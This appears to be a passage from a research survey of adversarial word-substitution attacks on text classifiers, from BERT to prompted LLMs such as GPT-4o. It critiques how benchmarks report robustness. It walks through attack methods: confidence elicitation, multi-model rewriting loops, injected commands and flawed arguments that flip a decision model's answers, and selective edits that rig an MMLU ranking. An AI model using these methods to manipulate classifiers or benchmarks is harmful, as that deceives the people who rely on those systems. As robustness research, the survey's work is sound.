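Training BERT at a high temperature gained 31 points on film-review sentences from Rotten Tomatoes in the tests of Wang and Lin, who describe no calibration, but only 5 points in the calibrated tests of Raina and colleagues. The two groups also tested several of the same other defences and networks, so their rankings can be compared. Both groups trained at a temperature of 10, attacked with TextFooler at its default settings, and took their PGD and FreeLB settings from the library released by Li and colleagues. The table compares their results for DeBERTa.

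| Training | Wang and Lin, no calibration described | Raina and colleagues, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.94% | 17.80% |
| PGD | 5.35% | 19.90% |
| FreeLB | 8.63% | 19.50% |
| Temperature of 10 | 47.84% | 23.23% |

High-temperature training leads PGD by 42 points in the first column and by about 3 in the second. The 23.23% is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 2.65 points, so the smaller lead is uncertain. Raina and colleagues also trained DeBERTa on texts with misspellings from the DeepWordBug attack, and that model scored 22.36%.

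The two experiments differed in their training. Raina and colleagues normalised the gradients in their high-temperature training and trained for five epochs (passes through the training texts), while Wang and Lin trained for four and picked the learning rate on validation texts. The two groups may also have used different versions of DeBERTa. But other networks show the same pattern. With RoBERTa, the temperature of 10 added 35.7 points in Wang and Lin's experiment and 5.0 points in Raina and colleagues'. When Raina and colleagues skipped calibration, at a temperature of 200, they measured 56.62% for DeBERTa, much closer to Wang and Lin's figure than to their own calibrated figures. Most of the lead in the newer benchmark therefore probably comes from uninformative scores. Wang and Lin could settle the question by calibrating their trained networks and running the attacks again.

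A gain of about five points would still make high-temperature training worthwhile, because training RoBERTa on SST-2 this way took only 1.1 times as long as usual, compared with 6.3 times as long with PGD.

Undefended BERT's accuracy under attack on Rotten Tomatoes sentences was 3.94% in Wang and Lin's test and 21.01% in Raina and colleagues', although its clean accuracy was almost equal (85.55% and 85.08%). Both tests used TextFooler from the same library, with settings described as default. Calibration does not account for the 17-point gap, and neither article explains it. The gap is larger than the gain from any defence in Wang and Lin's table for BERT except the two high-temperature methods, so two experiments are not necessarily comparable just because both report default settings. Reporting the library version and the saved attack configuration would be more useful.

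Attacking the full test set reduces the sampling error on SST-2 to about two points, but it does not solve any of these problems, because a failure of the attack can affect all 1,821 sentences as easily as a sample of 100.

### A success rate of 0%

*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) concludes that RoBERTa and Flan-T5, a model that answers by generating text, are remarkably resilient, but the counts behind its percentages do not support this. The paper reports an attack success rate of 0% for both models. For BERT, the third model tested, it reports that TextFooler succeeded 93.75% of the time and cut accuracy from 48% to 3%.

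| Model | Attack | Texts sampled | Texts attacked | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | TextFooler | 100 | 48 | 45 |
| BERT | BERT-Attack | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| Flan-T5 | TextFooler | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| RoBERTa | BERT-Attack | 20 | 7 | 0 |

Each 0% attack success rate is based on about seven of 20 texts, because the models misclassified the rest before any attack. (For Flan-T5, the sample size of 20 is inferred from its reported accuracy of 35% and the size of the other small tests.) An attack that succeeds on 35% of texts would still fail on seven in a row about 5% of the time. RoBERTa may have had only four attacked texts, because one table gives its original accuracy as 20%, although another gives 35%.

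The clean accuracies are a more serious problem, because a BERT classifier that scores 48% on SST-2 has not learned the task. SST-2 has two classes of similar size, so guessing gives about 50%, and the fine-tuned BERT in Wang and Lin's benchmark scored 91.54%. Gidatkar and colleagues describe no fine-tuning, and the models they name are the general pretrained versions, so the final layers of BERT and RoBERTa probably still had random weights.

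A classifier with an untrained final layer can look perfectly robust. If it labels every text positive, it will be right on every positive text and no substitution will change its answer, so the attack's success rate will be 0%. A random final layer can also give every text a probability close to 50%, in which case almost any swap may change the label, which would explain BERT's apparent fragility. Either way, the success rate reflects the untrained layer and gives little information about the rest of the network. In Wang and Lin's test, a properly fine-tuned RoBERTa kept only 7.80% accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler.

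The models were also tested against different attacks, Flan-T5 only against TextFooler and RoBERTa only against BERT-Attack, so the results cannot rank one above the other. It is also uncertain which dataset was used for RoBERTa. It is described as SQuAD v2, a collection of questions about encyclopaedia articles, but the texts averaged 8.7 words, the same average as the SST-2 texts in BERT's small test. That length suggests that the SST-2 texts were phrases from GLUE's training file, since full sentences average about 20 words.

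Gidatkar and colleagues also conclude that effective safeguards often require substantial computing resources, citing the average of 240 queries per text that BERT-Attack made against RoBERTa. But the attacker makes those queries, and they don't add to the computation needed to run the model normally. Li and colleagues instead treat a higher number of queries as a sign of robustness.

### Conditions in other recent work

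The choice of attack can determine whether a training method appears to improve or reduce robustness. The 2025 study *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* tests BERT with TextFooler and with A2T, a faster attack designed for use during training. On one dataset, BERT had a clean accuracy of 78.0%, which fell to 58.2% under A2T and 26.0% under TextFooler. When BERT was trained on another dataset beforehand, its accuracy was lower under A2T (54.2%) but higher under TextFooler (29.0%). These differences are small, but a researcher who ran only one of the attacks would not have seen that the effect of the extra training depended on the attack.

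*Evasion Attacks* (2026) uses surface changes fixed in advance instead of an automated attack. The test is easy to repeat on any classifier, but it measures robustness only to those changes, so it gives a much looser upper bound on robust accuracy than an automated search would.

Papers on defences still tend to claim a new best result. Dang and Ma do so for their embedding purifier, MC²F, published in March 2026. On AG News, MC²F reaches 53.8% accuracy under TextFooler, slightly above the 51.5% of FreeLB++ in the 2021 benchmark, and 45.3% under BERT-Attack, below RanMASK's 49.5%. But the undefended classifiers differed by more than four points between the two experiments, so these figures do not show which defence is best. *Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2026) reports better results than leading defences on four datasets under four attacks. Its method hides suspicious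 words at prediction time, so the result depends on whether the attacks could query the system with this step included.

Copying results from older tables saves computing time but can spread errors. Bouri and Saoud's 2025 comparison lists an accuracy of 10.3% for undefended BERT on IMDB under TextFooler, the same figure Li and colleagues published. But it lists 9.5% for SAFER, where Li and colleagues reported 39.5%. The most likely explanation is a dropped digit, which makes the second-best defence on IMDB look less accurate than undefended BERT.

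Other authors now state their limits more fully. For example, Guo and colleagues reported results at three query budgets in 2026. But no common set of limits has replaced the 2021 set, which Wang and Lin did not adopt.

### A reporting checklist

Each item in the left column would have exposed or prevented the distortion beside it.

| What to report | Distortion |
|---|---|
| The source and number of candidate words, every threshold with its formula, the caps on changed words and queries, and the software version | One added word filter cut PWWS's success rate on AG News from 64.95% to 16.38% against the same classifier |
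| Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack for the undefended classifier, from the same experiment | Undefended BERT scored between 12.5% and 36.8% on AG News under TextFooler |
| The dataset version, the number of texts sampled and the number attacked | Success rates of 0% came from about seven texts each |
| Every defence under every attack, with the combined accuracy text by text | FreeLB++ came first on AG News under TextFooler and seventh under BERT-Attack |
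| Results on more than one network | Two forms of label smoothing changed places between RoBERTa and DeBERTa |
| Whether the defender had the attacker's synonyms or attacked texts | A shared synonym list raised SAFER from 31.8% to 46.6% |
| The settings tried for each defence, including the rivals | A different limit raised PGD from 24.8% to 43.6% |
| Results of attacks rerun on the complete defended system | On reused texts, a copy of BERT with a new random seed seemed to gain 73 points on IMDB |
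| Accuracy after calibration and under a hard-label attack | Rescaling the logits raised DeBERTa from 17.82% to 54.35% without changing any label |
| For defences that vote, accuracy with averaged logits | Voting raised RanMASK with 5% of words hidden from 21.5% to 68.6% |
| Results from several training runs | Three runs of RoBERTa on IMDB scored 16.0%, 17.2% and 27.5% under PWWS |
| Human labels for a sample of the successful altered texts | Discounting texts whose true label had changed raised BERT on AG News from 19.1% to about 34% |
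| The origin of every copied figure | SAFER's 39.5% on IMDB apparently became 9.5% |

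## Large language models as the classifier under attack

A large language model can classify texts without the fine-tuning that BERT needs. The prompt contains the text and the possible labels, and the model answers with one of the labels. Word-substitution attacks also work against prompted classifiers, but the robust accuracy of these classifiers is harder to define and takes more computation to measure.

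### Prompts, sampling and cost

A prompted model's label depends on the prompt as well as the text, so a robust accuracy figure applies only to the model and prompt used to measure it. The model may misclassify an altered text under one prompt but classify it correctly under another. For unaltered texts, *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reduces this dependence by averaging scores over four versions of the prompt.

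The model's answer can also change between identical requests, because language models often sample each word from a probability distribution. The softmax temperature controls how random the sampling is, and near 0 the model almost always writes the most probable word. As with randomised defences, the measured accuracy therefore depends on how many requests are used to decide each label.

Many commercial services return only the written answer, which limits an attacker to hard labels. With an open model, anyone can read the probability of each label, so score-based attacks still work. A score can also come from a second prompt, such as the one in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026), which asks the open model Gemma 4 31B whether a proposed sentiment label is true or false.

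Each query to a large language model also takes more computation. At TextFooler's average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review, an attacker would send about 244,000 words to attack one review and 244 million to attack a sample of 1,000. Certification takes a similar number of queries, since CluCERT labels 1,000 copies of each text.

### Using the model's stated confidence

*Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) gets a score from a service that returns only text by asking the model how sure it is. For each candidate text, one prompt requests 20 guesses at the label, and a second requests a confidence for each guess on a five-step scale from "lowest" to "highest". Each guess gives its class 1 point, plus 1 to 5 points for the stated confidence. A class's share of the total serves as its probability, and the total includes one extra point that belongs to no class.

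Suppose the attacker requests only four guesses for "a moving and funny film". The model answers "positive" three times with high confidence and "negative" once with the lowest confidence, which gives "positive" 15 of 18 points, or 83%. For "a moving and comical film", the model might give two positive guesses, with medium and low confidence, and two negative ones with low confidence. "Positive" then gets 7 of 14 points, or 50%. The label is still positive, but the attacker has learned that replacing "funny" with "comical" lowers the score for "positive".

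The attack chooses up to five words at random and tries replacing them with neighbours from counter-fitted vectors. It keeps a swap that lowers the score of the current class if the text's angular similarity to the original is at least 0.84. Formento and colleagues tested the attack on prompted Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with 500 texts per dataset and a temperature near 0. They compared it with the hard-label attacks TextHoaxer and SSPAttack, and with Self-Fool, which prompts the target model to replace words with synonyms.

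| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy | Success, Self-Fool | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | Confidence elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 90.56% | 2.22% | 8.43% | 9.73% | 19.73% |
| Llama-3-8B, AG News | 61.62% | 0.33% | 19.41% | 26.71% | 30.74% |
| Mistral-7B, SST-2 | 87.87% | 3.57% | 16.08% | 14.08% | 17.94% |
| Mistral-7B, AG News | 65.99% | not given | 26.43% | 20.00% | 38.33% |

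Confidence elicitation has the highest success rate in every row. Its lead is clear for Llama on SST-2 and Mistral on AG News, but its other two leads, 4.0 and 1.9 points, are within the sampling error for separate samples.

The saving in queries depends on whether the average covers only successful attacks or all texts. On SST-2 with Llama, successful attacks took an average of 26 queries, compared with 83 for SSPAttack and 171 for TextHoaxer. Over all texts, the averages were 22, 11 and 25, respectively. The hard-label attacks probably stop early when their random starting text doesn't change the label. Eliciting 20 guesses and 20 confidences also takes longer than asking for one label, and the whole test took 17.5 hours, compared with 6.5 for TextHoaxer.

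These success rates are far below those of TextFooler against BERT, but they do not show that the language models are more robust, because the attack tries only a few words, in random order. When Formento and colleagues instead ranked the words by the effect of deleting each one, the success rate against Llama on SST-2 rose from 19.73% to 28.32%. In a smaller test on about 100 sentences, raising the number of candidates per word from 10 to 50 increased the success rate from 20.0% to 32.56%.

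They also attacked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, apparently on 100 texts per dataset. The stronger attack in the table ranks the words by deletion, tries 50 candidates for each, and may change up to 10 words on SST-2 and 20 on AG News.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Success, SSPAttack | Confidence elicitation | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94% to 96% | 5.32% | 14.58% | 28.42% |
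| AG News | 87% to 88% | 1.14% | 9.20% | 14.77% |

By contrast, Guo and colleagues' LBA attack changed a GPT-4o model's label for 71.7% of Rotten Tomatoes sentences. Those sentences resemble SST-2's, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in the attacks and their constraints.

Formento and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the label changes and the text passes the similarity filter. In one of their examples, "a refreshingly serious look at young women" became "a blithely serious heed at young women", and Llama's label changed from positive to negative. Replacing "refreshingly" removed the only clear word of praise, so a person might no longer call the sentence positive either.

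### Successes that come from random answers

Formento and colleagues repeated the main experiment at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the answers more random.

| Model and dataset | SSPAttack, near 0 | SSPAttack, 0.7 | Confidence elicitation, near 0 | Confidence elicitation, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 9.73% | 5.42% | 19.73% | 35.79% |
| Llama-3-8B, AG News | 26.71% | 19.14% | 30.74% | 39.86% |
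| Mistral-7B, SST-2 | 14.08% | 9.98% | 17.94% | 25.64% |
| Mistral-7B, AG News | 20.00% | 10.80% | 38.33% | 78.44% |

An attack that stops at the first wrong label can succeed by chance. The attack averaged about 43 queries per text on AG News. If each query had a 2% chance of returning a wrong label regardless of wording, 43 queries would produce at least one wrong label 58% of the time (1 − 0.98^43), so random errors could explain much of the rise for Mistral. Labelling each finished text several more times would separate random errors from those caused by the changed wording. Randomness has the opposite effect on SSPAttack, perhaps because a chance return to the correct label makes the attack undo a useful repair.

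### Texts rewritten by language models

A language model can also write the altered text. In *From Insight to Exploit*, one model explains why the target gave a text its label, a second turns the explanation into instructions, and a third rewrites the text. If the target still gives the correct label, or the new text differs too much from the original, the cycle repeats for up to eight rounds. The same underlying model can fill all the roles. The rewriting can change whole sentences, so it goes beyond word substitution.

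The targets were prompted versions of GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, and the texts came from spam, hate-speech, toxic-comment and fake-news collections. None of the tests used SST-2, AG News or IMDB. The table gives the success rates and the average Universal Sentence Encoder cosine similarity between the original and altered texts.

| Task | Success, GPT-4o | Average cosine | Success, Llama-3-70B | Average cosine |
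|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 51.51% | 0.50 | 63.54% | 0.43 |
| Hate speech | 96.81% | 0.52 | 98.88% | 0.10 |
| Toxic comments | 75.00% | 0.46 | 86.00% | 0.27 |
| Fake news | 65.48% | 0.65 | 100.00% | 0.69 |

An older attack gives a language model fixed instructions to add typing errors, swap synonyms or paraphrase. It succeeded on at most 1.15% of texts. The attack does not use the target's answers to guide its changes, so its low success rate is only weak evidence of robustness to a word-substitution search.

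A language model scored each rewritten text from 1 to 10 for how similar its meaning was to the original, and a text needed at least 7 from GPT-4o or 6 from Llama. *From Insight to Exploit* gives a good reason not to rely on sentence encoders for this check. A sentence calling a project "a complete success" and one calling it "a complete failure" had an encoder cosine similarity of 0.82, while GPT-4o scored their similarity at 1.

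However, the model's scores were also unreliable. Manual inspection found that hateful and toxic texts had often become less aggressive. In one example, an insulting term for a woman in a tweet became "this person". In another, the false claim that a congressman was responsible for a loan guarantee became a claim that he supported it. If a rewritten message is no longer hateful or false, the classifier's new label is correct. The article gives no human ratings, so readers can't estimate how often this happened.

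The altered texts also transferred well. Those made with GPT-4o fooled other classifiers 68% to 100% of the time, whereas BERT correctly classified nearly 90% of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool simpler networks. The classifiers may share a weakness, but the transfer rate would also be high if many of the altered texts no longer fit their original labels.

### Arguments and commands

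In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared word edits with other changes on Jev, a language model that returns decisions instead of text, such as the probability that a statement is true or a choice among several options. Their 862 questions cover topics such as customer support and content moderation, and do not come from SST-2, AG News or IMDB.

In most of the attacks, a language model proposed edits, and Jev's probabilities guided the search. Hu and colleagues attacked only questions that Jev answered correctly. They then sent each finished text to Jev three times and counted the attack as a success if at least two answers were wrong.

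| Change to the input | Correct decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Options in a new order | 2.4% |
| One passage paraphrased | 8.0% |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 9.1% |
| Characters changed | 24.1% |
| A third party's opinion added | 57.5% |
| Irrelevant background added | 67.4% |
| A flawed argument for a wrong answer added | 77.2% |
| A command to give a particular answer added | 92.0% |

Unaltered questions got a wrong answer in 0.17% of repeated requests, so chance explains almost none of these results. One customer asked how many disposable virtual cards they could make per day, and Jev correctly chose the option about limits. Replacing words with synonyms left its confidence at 1.00. Adding an argument that the question was really about the account balance made Jev choose the account balance option instead, with a confidence of at least 0.96.

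Most of these additions leave every original word in place, and a careful reader would give the same answer as before. But no perturbation space built from substitution sets includes them. A classifier could therefore have high robust accuracy against synonym substitution and still fail on most texts that contain a misleading argument.

The 9.1% for synonyms can't be compared directly with TextFooler's results on BERT. For 586 of the questions, the reference answer was the one Jev had given consistently in ten runs. This favours questions that Jev answers consistently, and small edits are less likely to change those answers. Hu and colleagues checked most of these answers with other language models, which agreed almost every time, but the selection still favours stable questions.

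Language models also checked whether the edits preserved the correct answer, and rejected 31% of the synonym edits and 57% of the background additions. A similar check would have made the success rates in *From Insight to Exploit* easier to interpret.

The search mattered as much for Jev as it does for BERT, and a single round of synonym replacement would have made Jev look almost completely robust. In a sample covering all the attacks, the first proposed edit changed 13.1% of decisions and the full search changed 43.2%. For edits to characters, words and sentences together, the first proposed edit succeeded 0.8% of the time.

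Hu and colleagues then gave the finished texts to eight open decision models. The synonym edits changed 3.2% to 10.4% of the models' correct decisions, and the flawed arguments changed 55.0% to 96.0%. The texts were not tailored to these models, so a search aimed at each model would probably succeed more often.

### Small edits that change a ranking

Word substitution can also change which language model appears best. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) altered 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. They ran BAE against one of three models at a time, using that model's probabilities for the four answers, and then gave the altered questions to all three.

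| Model | Original questions | After attack on Qwen2-7B | After attack on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 74% | 52% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 60% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | 59% | 51% | 53% |

The attack moved Qwen from first place to second, about level with Mistral. Someone could publish only the altered questions and present them as a neutral robustness test, even though they were chosen to fool Qwen.

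Dubrovsky and colleagues then accepted an edit only if the target model answered wrongly and the other models answered correctly. Under this rule, an attack on Qwen2-7B lowered its score from 74% to 58%, while the score of the smaller Qwen2-1.5B rose from 58% to 62%. The attack erased the larger model's 16-point lead, though the final 4-point difference is within the sampling error for 285 questions.

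Some of the larger reported drops are unreliable. In one, Llama falls from 69% to 40%, but the 69% covers all subjects and the 40% covers only college chemistry questions.

### Test texts in the training data

Correct answers from the other models do not prove that an edit has preserved a question's meaning, because the question and its answer may have been in a model's training data. The model could then give the memorised answer to the altered version, even if the new wording called for a different one. Dubrovsky and colleagues acknowledge that parts of MMLU may overlap with the models' training data.

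SST-2, AG News and IMDB have all been public for more than a decade, so a language model may have memorised their labels. This would raise clean accuracy, but it could make the model seem either more or less robust under attack. A model that still recognises a review after a few swaps will seem more robust than it would on a new review, whereas the attack will seem stronger if the swaps prevent recognition. The prompts in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) name SST-2 and AG News, which might make a memorised label easier to retrieve. Attacking both old reviews and ones written after the model's training ended would help to measure the effect.

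### Clean accuracy and the missing tests

Wang and Lin left language models out of their 2025 benchmark mainly because Llama3-8B and Phi3-3.8B had lower clean accuracy than fine-tuned BERT-style encoders. They argued that high accuracy under attack or a low attack success rate would be misleading without that context. They also pointed out that results depend on the prompt, which makes fair comparisons difficult.

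| Classifier | Use | SST-2 | AG News | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | fine-tuned | 91.54% | not tested | Wang and Lin |
| DeBERTa | fine-tuned | 95.22% | not tested | Wang and Lin |
| Phi3-3.8B | prompted | 85.93% | not tested | Wang and Lin |
| Llama3-8B | prompted | 89.46% | not tested | Wang and Lin |
| Llama-3-8B | prompted for 20 guesses | 90.56% | 61.62% | Formento and colleagues |
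| GPT-4o | prompted for 20 guesses | 94% to 96% | 87% to 88% | Formento and colleagues |

Llama scored about two points below BERT on SST-2, which is a weak reason to exclude it. Wang and Lin also reproduce results of 92% to 98% for the older ChatGPT-3.5, depending on the prompt. GPT-4o scored about as high as fine-tuned DeBERTa, so low clean accuracy is no longer a general reason not to test prompted models on this dataset.

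The objection is stronger for AG News, where fine-tuned BERT scores about 94%. The boundaries between the four topics are partly a convention of the dataset, which a model can learn through fine-tuning but may not learn from a short prompt. For example, an item about a technology company's profits could be Business or Sci/Tech. Encoders that have not been fine-tuned on the task also do worse on AG News than on IMDB. *BTZSC* (2026), a comparison of such models, reports that bart-large-mnli had a macro-F1 score (the average of the per-class F1 scores) of 0.73 on AG News and 0.93 on IMDB.

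Newer models have closed most of the gap with fine-tuned encoders on other tasks. On Nepali sentiment, *NEPSEE* (2026) reports macro-F1 scores of 0.882 to 0.896 for prompted versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 0.867 and 0.877 for two fine-tuned encoders. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, the three best prompted systems, including GPT-6 Luna, averaged zero to about two points below encoders fine-tuned on the same kind of data. These results undermine the case for excluding language models, but they do not measure robustness because the texts were unaltered.

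As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published results for word-substitution attacks on current frontier models, whether prompted or fine-tuned, on SST-2, AG News or IMDB. The newest model with such results appears to be the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and those results cover only SST-2 and AG News.
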